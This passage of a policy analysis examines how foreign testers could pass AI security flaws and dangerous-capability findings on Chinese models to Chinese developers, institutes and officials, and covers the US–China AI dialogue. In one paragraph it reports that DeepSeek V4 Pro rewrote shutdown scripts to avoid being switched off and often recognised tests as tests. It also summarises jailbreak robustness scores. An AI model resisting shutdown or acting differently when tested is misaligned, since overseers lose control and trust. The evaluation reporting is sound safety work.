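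The Chinese wording of the rules, which Duan and Xie reproduce, bans *illegally* collecting, selling or publishing information about vulnerabilities. The English summaries in The Record and ITPro leave out "illegally", which makes the rules sound harsher than they are. Ordinary security research remains lawful in China, within the limits on publication and on sharing abroad.

### State security and the reluctant sender

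Many foreign researchers dislike the two-day rule because the reports may reach spies. MIIT receives them before most vendors could have written, tested and distributed a fix, so spies could use the flaws while they are still unrepaired.

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They found that MIIT's platform shares reports with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team. CNCERT/CC gives access to technical partners, including a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign hacking. Lawfare, which interviewed Cary and Del Rosso, describes the rules as "effectively supporting efforts to stockpile software vulnerabilities". According to B2B Cyber Security's summary, the think tank's experts suspect that the ministry's database supplies some of the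 previously unknown flaws that Chinese state hackers use.

Cary and Del Rosso showed that intelligence officers had access to the reports, and it would be surprising if the officers never looked at them. The evidence that the reports led to attacks is considerably weaker. It is hard to prove that a particular attack began with a particular vendor's report, because hackers can discover the same flaw independently. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but no American law requires every software vendor to give the government its incoming reports within two days.

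How much this should worry a sender depends on the flaw. Fear of state security is a poor reason to stay silent about a hole in DeepSeek's own servers, because the people at risk are DeepSeek's users and the Chinese state has easier ways to get data from a Chinese company than hacking it. In the Wiz case, DeepSeek also closed the hole so quickly that a report to MIIT would have described a problem that no longer existed.

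This reason is much stronger when the flaw is in shared software. Companies everywhere run language models with the same few open-source programs. If a Chinese developer maintains one of them, MIIT could learn from a report to that developer how to break into servers in Europe and America weeks before their owners can protect themselves. The sender can reduce the danger by including a fix with the report, so that the developer can release the new version within the two days.

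Evidence of a dangerous capability raises a similar worry, because the most convincing proof is the harmful output itself, such as attack code or information that would help a bioterrorist. A tester can send only scores and a description. This limits the harm if the message reaches the wrong reader, but it leaves an honest reader with much less to check.

### MIIT's platform and CNCERT/CC

A tester can inform the state directly. Article 10 of the 2021 rules encourages any organisation or individual who finds a flaw to report it to platforms run by MIIT, the police or CNCERT/CC, or to the database of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Foreign analysts identify the center as part of the Ministry of State Security. The article does not distinguish between Chinese and foreign finders, so the obstacles for a foreigner are practical, above all the language.

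These databases list product flaws, and a useful entry tells other users which version is affected and what to install instead. MIIT's platform is therefore a reasonable place to report a security hole in DeepSeek's app or in published software. It is less suited to a server that leaks data, which only DeepSeek can fix. It is poorly suited to a dangerous capability, because the model is working as its developer built it and the 2021 rules have no category for products that are dangerous because of what they can do.

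CNCERT/CC is easier to approach from abroad than MIIT. It belongs to FIRST, the worldwide forum of incident response teams, and helped to found APCERT, the equivalent for Asia and the Pacific. Such teams exist partly to warn each other. When an attack on a Japanese bank comes from a server in Shanghai, for example, the Japanese team needs a contact in China. CNCERT/CC has long taken reports by email and in English. A researcher who doesn't want to contact it directly can ask her own national team to forward the message, which also means that it comes from a sender CNCERT/CC recognises.

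CNCERT/CC's engineers can judge a service flaw, and they may also be able to judge findings about dangerous capabilities. According to Asia Society, CNCERT/CC worked with the standards committee TC260 on version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. That version covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some people in or near the organisation have therefore already thought about dangerous capabilities, even though its ordinary work is with botnets and phishing sites.

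CNCERT/CC can't order a developer to change anything, but it works with the CAC, which can, and with emergency bodies linked to MIIT and the police ministry. Asia Society expects threat assessments about AI from the CAC and its associated security channels to move quickly towards the top of the party, because Cai Qi, a member of its seven-man Standing Committee and Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits above that part of the system. This applies to assessments that Chinese officials have written, so a foreign email would first have to persuade someone at CNCERT/CC to write one.

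### Incident reports within hours

Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) points out that several sets of rules require Chinese AI companies to report incidents, often at short notice. The CAC added a general set with its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators must inform their provincial cyberspace office within four hours. A leak of more than a million people's personal data is serious enough for these deadlines to apply.

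The CAC opened a hotline (12387), a website and an email address to receive the reports. The measures require operators to report, but they also encourage members of the public to report serious incidents. The five-digit hotline number probably doesn't work from a foreign telephone, so anyone abroad would do better to use the website or email address.

American deadlines are much longer. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both states if lives are in immediate danger. A foreign tester therefore has no reason to think that the Chinese system is laxer, at least on speed.

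The weakness of the Chinese measures is that they count something as an incident only if it has harmed a network, a system or the data in it. An exposed database qualifies if it held enough people's data, but a model that can break into networks doesn't qualify until somebody uses it to do so. Even then, the victim company has to report the break-in, and the model's developer may never hear of it.

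California's law has much the same gap. Its definition covers stolen weights and loss of control when they lead to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test. A laboratory result showing that a model *could* help an attacker fits none of these. Google DeepMind comes closer in its safety framework, where it says it aims to inform governments if one of its models reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. That aim is voluntary, has no deadline and covers only Google's own models. China is therefore not unusual in lacking a form for reporting such results.

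### The emergency guide and the national plan

Chinese officials have also been preparing specifically for AI emergencies. On 22 September 2025, TC260 released practice guidelines on how AI service providers should respond to security incidents. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, summarises them.

The guidelines sort incidents into three types. *Content security* incidents involve illegal or harmful output. *Data security* incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data. *Cyber attacks* include attempts to alter a model or to overload a service until it stops working. The company then assigns the incident one of four grades, based on the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. AI-generated misinformation on a scale that threatens national security would belong in the highest grade,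 and a mass leak of sensitive personal data in the second highest.

Before an incident, a company should appoint a response team, train it, hold drills and keep a library of test questions up to date. It should also monitor the model's inputs and outputs, with automatic alerts. When an incident occurs, the team classifies it, starts the response plan, contains the damage by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notifies the regulators if the case is significant. Afterwards, the team reviews the incident and corrects its procedures.

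This is all sensible for the service flaw. It would have given DeepSeek a plan for when Wiz's messages arrived, including whom to tell.

The guidelines cover dangerous capabilities in much less detail. Concordia AI finds only brief references to cyberattacks that use AI, and nothing about other dangerous misuse or loss of control. The guidelines' examples of content incidents include an AI system that shares techniques for cyberattacks, hacking or data theft, but there is no similar example for biological weapons. A foreign tester could cite the cyberattack example in a report about a Chinese chat service, and it is a closer fit than anything in the CAC's algorithm rules.

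The grading system would still work against her. It measures damage to services, losses to businesses and harm to society, and a laboratory test causes none of these. A company that applied the criteria honestly could give a model with alarming hacking skills the lowest grade, which also covers rude chatbots, and raise the grade only after a disaster. The suggested remedies are designed for a service that the company controls, so they would not affect downloaded weights.

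The 2025 National Emergency Response Plan is at the top of the system. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that the plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. They also note that Xi has repeatedly called for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and has recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. This gives officials a reason to take warnings about AI seriously. But Elmgren and Koh judge that incident reporting inside both China and the United States is still underdeveloped, which limits the plan's usefulness. Foreign tests could help China detect AI emergencies in advance, since it has very little capacity to do so even as its capacity to respond grows.

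### Reporting a service flaw

A researcher in Canada who finds an open database like the one Wiz found should report it in Chinese and English, writing to the developer's security contact if there is one and otherwise using Wiz's method. The message needs the database's address, the time she saw the data and a short explanation of how to confirm the problem. She doesn't need to download any conversations, and doing so would look like theft.

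Her message could lead to an official report even if she never contacts an official. If the exposed records concern more than a million people, the company must inform the provincial cyberspace office within hours, and after her message it can no longer claim it didn't know. If the cause is a flaw in a software product, the vendor must inform MIIT within two days. The authorities may therefore learn of her discovery before she has any sign that her message was read.

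She can check for herself whether the database is still open. If it is after a day or two, the natural next step is to report it to CNCERT/CC, either directly or through the Canadian government's cyber centre. After that, she can still complain to the CAC, which can order the repair. She should publish only once the database is secured. The most likely disappointment is that the problem is fixed but she gets no reply, as happened to Wiz, and most security researchers would accept that.

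### Reporting a dangerous capability

Now suppose she finds that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and the developer will publish the model's weights next week. The developer is still the right first recipient, because it can postpone the release on its own authority, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The security inbox is probably the wrong address, because if the company's security staff think like most of those in the study by Piao and colleagues, they will close the report as out of scope. The researchers who signed the model's technical report are a better choice, because they can rerun a test and understand the result, and some of them will care about it.

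If the company does nothing, the finding may well stop there. A capability is not a product flaw under the 2021 rules, so the two-day reporting duty doesn't apply. The four-hour duty doesn't apply either, because the capability has harmed no network. The company could therefore keep the message to itself without clearly breaking either rule. The automatic transfer to the state that makes some foreigners nervous about reporting a service flaw would not happen in the case where they would most want it.

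The tester should therefore send a copy to CNCERT/CC at the same time, with the scores, the name of any public test she used and an offer to explain the method. She could accurately describe the finding as a threat to Chinese networks, which CNCERT/CC's engineers can understand. Even if they have no influence over the release, they can help Chinese hospitals and power companies prepare for the attacks that the model makes easier.

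None of these channels works well for findings about biology. CNCERT/CC's expertise is in networks, and its staff would need outside help to tell whether a model's laboratory instructions were accurate. The vulnerability rules and the incident measures weren't designed for such findings, and the emergency guidelines leave them out. A tester with evidence about biological weapons could write only to the developer, and would depend on someone there being able to consult a virologist.

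## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the experts around it

Some Chinese research institutes could assess findings about both biology and hacking. Several of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. CnAISDA can't order developers to do anything. It exists mainly to talk to foreigners, so a foreign tester is more likely to get a reply from it than from a complaint office or a vulnerability database.

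### A network launched in Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Other countries followed, and the institutes formed an international network that at first left China out, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Several Chinese groups wanted to serve as China's institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), describes rival bids during 2024, when new institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

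CnAISDA is a coalition, so the government didn't have to choose a winner. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The founders are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under MIIT: the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Its Chinese name includes the word "network" and puts "development" before "safety".

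The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget, and its website existed only in English. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

CnAISDA has ties to the government, but their form is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who speaks for CnAISDA in public, has said that it had government support from the start. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning body) has publicly confirmed this. Neither account names a department that supervises the network, so a tester who writes to CnAISDA can't tell which officials, if any, will see the message.

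CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and does not test models itself. But a foreign tester can quote the document CnAISDA presented in Paris, which calls for international efforts to curb the spread of dangerous models and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The Chinese version also calls for warnings about such systems, which is close to what a foreign tester wants to send.

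In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on testing frontier models during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, according to an announcement by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). They included delegation members from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Speakers presented Chinese safety benchmarks, and participants discussed how countries might recognise each other's standards. Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who opened the meeting, argued that open methods and reproducible tests build trust. The announcement mentions no arrangement for exchanging results about particular models.

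### The members' own tests

CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory all test models. According to Singer and colleagues, the tests cover risks ranging from damage to China's national image to help with making dangerous chemicals, and their quality is sometimes unclear. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a city-level body close to the network, has its own frontier-risk tests, which Tong, Zhao and colleagues published in *ForesightSafety Bench* in February 2026.

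The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in public. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. For each kind of danger, the framework sets a *red line*, an outcome nobody should accept, and a *yellow line*, an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and the developer can release it with ordinary precautions. A model above the yellow line needs stronger safeguards. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its release or even its development.

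The first round of tests covered seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. Every model fell in the green or yellow zone. In February 2026 the laboratory published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, with harder hacking scenarios. The update covers cyber offence, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It does not cover biology or chemistry, so a tester with a biological finding should ask whether the laboratory still has a team working on biological risks.

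The laboratory is a good place to send a result because it used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's own testing software, for its 2025 tests, as AI Frontiers notes. British testers could send their Shanghai colleagues the test itself in a format the laboratory has already used. This would avoid much of the argument about whether the two sides measured the same thing.

Tests like these matter because Chinese developers publish so few of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have done more testing in private, but an official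 who receives a foreign finding will often have no public Chinese result to compare it with.

### Concordia AI's results on Chinese models

Concordia AI has published more comparable results on Chinese models than most of CnAISDA's founders, though it is not a founder itself. It runs a public platform that tracks the risks of leading models in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of earlier results, reports that over one year the highest risk index rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. In cyber offence, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every area even though these models were among the most capable, so the index must reflect safeguards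 as well as ability.

In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. It launched a second version of the platform in July. In August, it reported in *AI Safety in China* that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes to the platform.

The most useful document for a foreign tester is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it. Concordia AI says it agreed the fee in advance, it alone designed the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not change or veto anything. The assessment compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

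DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the leading closed and open models in all five areas tested. The leading open model in each area was presumably GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, the only other open-weight models in the comparison. Concordia AI warns that weaker capabilities don't necessarily make a model safer to deploy, and it found DeepSeek's model clearly more willing than the others to attempt persuasion on harmful topics. The model could help users find and exploit security flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting.

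The model's safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its defences. Extra guardrails around the model recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the biggest gain in biology, but someone who downloads the weights can leave those guardrails out. The result is consistent with FAR.AI's findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two organisations ran different tests. A Chinese official would find it hard to dismiss the result as American propaganda, because it comes from a Beijing organisation that DeepSeek hired.

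In another test, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. These figures need more careful interpretation because Concordia AI also noticed that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test. It might rewrite the scripts more or less often if it treated the shutdown as real.

Concordia AI had access to the model only through DeepSeek's programming interface, so it couldn't retrain a copy to see how much more an attacker could extract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI itself wrote with Z.ai, explains that testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on the worst it can do. It says that before releasing weights, a developer should also have testers retrain the model for harmful purposes and measure the result.

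That document could make Z.ai easier to approach. The company has put its name to a standard under which assessors judge an open model by what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights with the safeguards removed, so it can hardly dismiss a foreign finding by saying that its own hosted service blocks the request. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The document also names three Z.ai employees among its contributors, and any of them would be a better recipient than a general security inbox.

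A developer could also use some of the document's arguments in reply. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk from a new model minimal if other models already offer the same help cheaply, so a tester should compare the model with what is already available. They also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Anyone reporting a finding like Apollo Research's, about GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training, would have to rely on the Shanghai framework instead.

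### From a test result to an official

Five people stand out as possible carriers. The table gives their posts and their known connections to the state, mostly from Singer and colleagues.

| Person | Main post | Connection to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; has chaired an advisory body of the science ministry |
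| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's School of Artificial Intelligence | China's only Turing Award winner; Xi Jinping wrote him a public letter of praise |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Institute of Automation; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Member of a national committee on AI governance |
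| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Runs a state-backed laboratory |

A finding would have to go from the foreign institute to a member that can repeat the test, then to one of these advisers, and then to a regulator. There is good evidence of contact between the foreign and Chinese sides. Singapore has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, the British institute has approached Chinese organisations, and foreign delegates attended the meeting in Shanghai. The members' ability to run tests is also documented, but their willingness to repeat an unwelcome foreign test of a Chinese company's model is an inference.

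Testers are closely connected to advisers because some of the advisers run the institutes that do the testing. Zhou's staff could repeat a test, and Yao's team at Tsinghua builds safety benchmarks.

The evidence is thinnest for the step from adviser to regulator. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, and point to a Politburo study session in April 2025 that warned of unprecedented risks from AI and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. They read this language as a hint that the group around CnAISDA is influencing the leadership. It may be, but getting an idea to the Politburo over several years is very different from getting a test result to a regulator within days. They describe no case in which a foreign finding reached a regulator through these advisers.

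Findings can reach the authorities more directly through CAICT, without the help of a famous adviser. CAICT is under MIIT, so a result it had replicated would already be inside the ministry's system. It also knows the companies, and the industry alliance it runs persuaded 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek did not sign the slightly expanded version that CnAISDA presented in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers.

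### Unofficial dialogues

Some of the same people meet foreigners in *Track 2 dialogues*, talks between experts who hold no official authority but whose governments often listen to them. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists and publish joint statements warning of extreme risks. Xue signed two of the first three. Fu's centre at Tsinghua has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks, including the Brookings Institution.

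These meetings put a foreign tester in touch with the right people, but they are an awkward place to present a finding about one company's model. The joint statements deal with general principles, and a Chinese scientist may not want to discuss DeepSeek's failings in front of a room of Americans. The meetings also follow a fixed schedule, and a model may be released between them. They would work better for settling things in advance, such as whom to email and what evidence that person would find convincing.

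Concordia AI does similar work, and its staff travel more. In October 2026 they briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco on Chinese AI safety and met technology companies in New York and Washington, according to a Politico report relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted. The October briefings mainly carried information from China to America, but Concordia AI could also pass a test result to China, since its staff have met OpenAI's and it works with both DeepSeek and Z.ai.

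### How much CnAISDA can do

The case for using CnAISDA rests mostly on its people. They include some of the few Chinese experts who have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, have standing in China, and know their foreign counterparts. AI Frontiers calls the network an authoritative formal channel for talking to China about AI safety.

The case against the association is that it represents China but cannot commit any part of the Chinese state. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions, while economic growth remained the priority at home. According to the AI Frontiers article, the association had taken little substantive action by late 2025. Both assessments come from the same three researchers, so the hopeful and sceptical views are better read as parts of one judgement than as a dispute. The 2026 workshop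 helped by moving the discussion towards test methods, but its announcement mentions no new staff, budget or authority.

Fu, the association's public spokeswoman, may also resist the conclusion that a foreign tester wants officials to draw. In February 2025 she defended open models against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who warns about their misuse. She granted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes their problems easier to detect. A tester could accept that argument and present the finding as an example of a problem detected this way.

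The United States has put BAAI on a trade blacklist, which makes American organisations wary of technical contact with it.

### A finding one week before release

Suppose a British government tester finds that a new Chinese model gives serious help with growing a dangerous virus. The developer already offers the model through its own service and will release the weights in a week.

She should write to the developer first, then to the Shanghai AI Laboratory the same day, with copies to CnAISDA's office at Tsinghua and to Xue. Her message should contain the scores, a comparison with models that people can already download, and the less sensitive part of the test in Inspect format. She can offer to discuss the dangerous questions separately with a named biologist.

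The laboratory could probably rerun the less sensitive questions within a few days through the developer's service. Checking whether the model's advice would work in a real laboratory would take much longer. Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek's model 15 weeks after the date in the model's version number, though the testing may have taken only part of that time.

If the scores agree, Zhou or Xue could write a short note to officials, or CAICT could raise the matter within MIIT. None of them has a duty to do so, and no rule requires officials to reply. The finding would most likely stop with an adviser who believes it but has not heard back, and the developer would publish the weights on schedule.

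After that, the framework Z.ai helped write leaves only "ecosystem-level responses", such as asking hosting platforms to restrict access and monitor use. The Chinese replication would still have some value, because it would give officials evidence from their own experts when they have to consider the developer's next model.

The service flaw doesn't belong on this route. A professor at Tsinghua can't close a database in Hangzhou, and every extra person who hears about the flaw before the repair could leak it.

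## The US–China government dialogue on AI

Talks between governments involve Chinese officials directly, whereas a finding that has convinced a professor at Tsinghua still has to be passed on to an official. The US and China have held such talks on AI since 2024, with one gap of more than two years, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a formal dialogue. Their meetings have produced two statements of principle about military AI, but probably could not yet be used to share a test result about one company's model.

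### Geneva, May 2024

The first round of the dialogue took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the science ministry, the planning commission, the CAC and MIIT took part in supporting roles.

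The other members of the Chinese delegation matter more than its leaders for passing on a foreign finding. If the Americans had presented a result about a Chinese model, a delegate from a body with power over the developer could have taken it back to Beijing.

The Americans raised general concerns instead, and even those discussions went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the White House's Tarun Chhabra and the State Department's Seth Center led a team of technical experts, but China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's view is that both sides sent generalists. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a technology-policy specialist can seem like an expert to a diplomat but a generalist to someone who tests models.

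The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint statement. The United States called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The American complaint was about China's own use of AI, which Geopolitechs suggests probably meant surveillance and disinformation, and not about how Chinese models could help criminals in the United States.

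Both governments signalled that they wanted to continue, but there was no second round until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander say the mismatch between the delegations stalled the talks. Geopolitechs points to the Trump administration, which was lukewarm about a safety dialogue and focused on chip exports. That can't explain why Biden's officials didn't arrange another meeting in the eight months before Trump returned to office. The election campaign and the limited results of the first round are probably better explanations. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest.

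One agreement came later, in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), credits the Geneva dialogue with this result. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a looser link, in which each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons and the negotiators only had to settle when and where to announce it. A principle of this kind is easier to agree on than a finding that GLM-5.3 can carry out cyberattacks, because it doesn't single out a company, rests on no disputed evidence and requires neither side to give anything up.

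### The restart in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

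Trump sounded less keen than his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start.

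On 4 September, Reuters described plans for the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return (Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The talks ultimately covered tariffs as well. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence about AI.

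None of the three officials whom Xinhua names regulates AI companies or tests models. Chen had reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, might attend, but Xinhua doesn't mention either. Specialists may have accompanied the named officials. Judging by the public record, New York was a worse place than Geneva to hand over a finding, because the CAC and MIIT took part at Geneva.

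Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own text. The American fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also mentions risks and benefits and puts the next round in November. Both texts include a channel for reporting incidents.

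The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, but Xinhua continued to write "AI". The new term doesn't limit the dialogue to machines cleverer than people, because Trump wants all American documents to use it for the same technology as "AI". A finding about an ordinary chatbot would still be within its scope. A tester who wants a Chinese official to read her letter should probably write "AI".

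### Did the November round take place?

After New York, Bessent told CNBC that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) article *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round on AI there. IANS had suggested in September that the promised "exchange" was just the leaders' meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of the results, given the day after the meeting, and mentions no regulators, testers or session of officials. The presidents' conversation, perhaps with some talks around it, most likely counted as the November round. If so, regulators and engineers may not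 have taken part.

The one AI result Bessent described was another principle, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also put it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should start without a human involved, which would not cover smaller ones. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Like the 2024 nuclear statement, it requires no evidence about any particular system.

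The two presidents were further apart on civilian AI, with Trump rejecting global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Such a plan could give the AI dialogue the timetable and named participants it needs. The next chance to settle these details is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

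### What each side wants to discuss

Bessent gave his fullest account of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For foreign testers, this is the most promising statement any official has made about the dialogue, but it comes from Bessent alone. The American fact sheet and the Chinese text are equally vague, promising only an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

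凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), published on the website of the broadcaster Phoenix TV, reported Bessent's plan to Chinese readers, including Washington's hope to exchange norms for testing large models. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In Phoenix's account, he offered cooperation in trade, technology and culture but said nothing specific about tests.

An essay on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) criticizes Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda and for leaving the United States to propose most of the topics. In 凤凰网's *2026年9月20日纽约中美经贸磋商* (2026), Phoenix commentator Lü Ningsi offers the kinder explanation that Washington likes to publicize concrete results, while Beijing stresses principles and avoids committing to details early. Under either explanation, Bessent's expectation does not amount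 to a Chinese promise.

Chinese experts are more forthcoming than their government. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, has proposed technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to share methods for testing models and for *red-teaming* (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). But she says the exchange must be reciprocal, that China won't submit to risk assessments that the United States alone has defined, and that safety must not become a pretext for treating open-source models as a security threat.

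A CAISI assessment is close to what Cai rules out, because Americans chose and scored the tests and some of the questions are private. A Chinese negotiator could use her objection to avoid discussing a result, even an accurate one.

Exchanging test methods could weaken that objection in advance. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that specialists from both governments meet regularly to share how they test models and reduce risks, without either side asking for a concession in return. They would not need to share findings about any named model. For example, if CAISI and a Chinese laboratory agreed in January on how to measure hacking ability, and CAISI sent Beijing a worrying score in April, the two sides could argue about the model instead of the test. This may be the most useful thing the dialogue can do for foreign testers, and it would also help them on every other route.

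Bessent's original aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That raises the harder subject of open models, because the easiest way for a criminal group to get a powerful model is to download an open one, and the best open models are Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the Americans not to press China on this, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies and because American policy also encourages open models. Their diplomatic case is fair, but following their advice would keep the dialogue away from whether to publish a model's weights, the decision that a finding about a dangerous capability is meant to influence.

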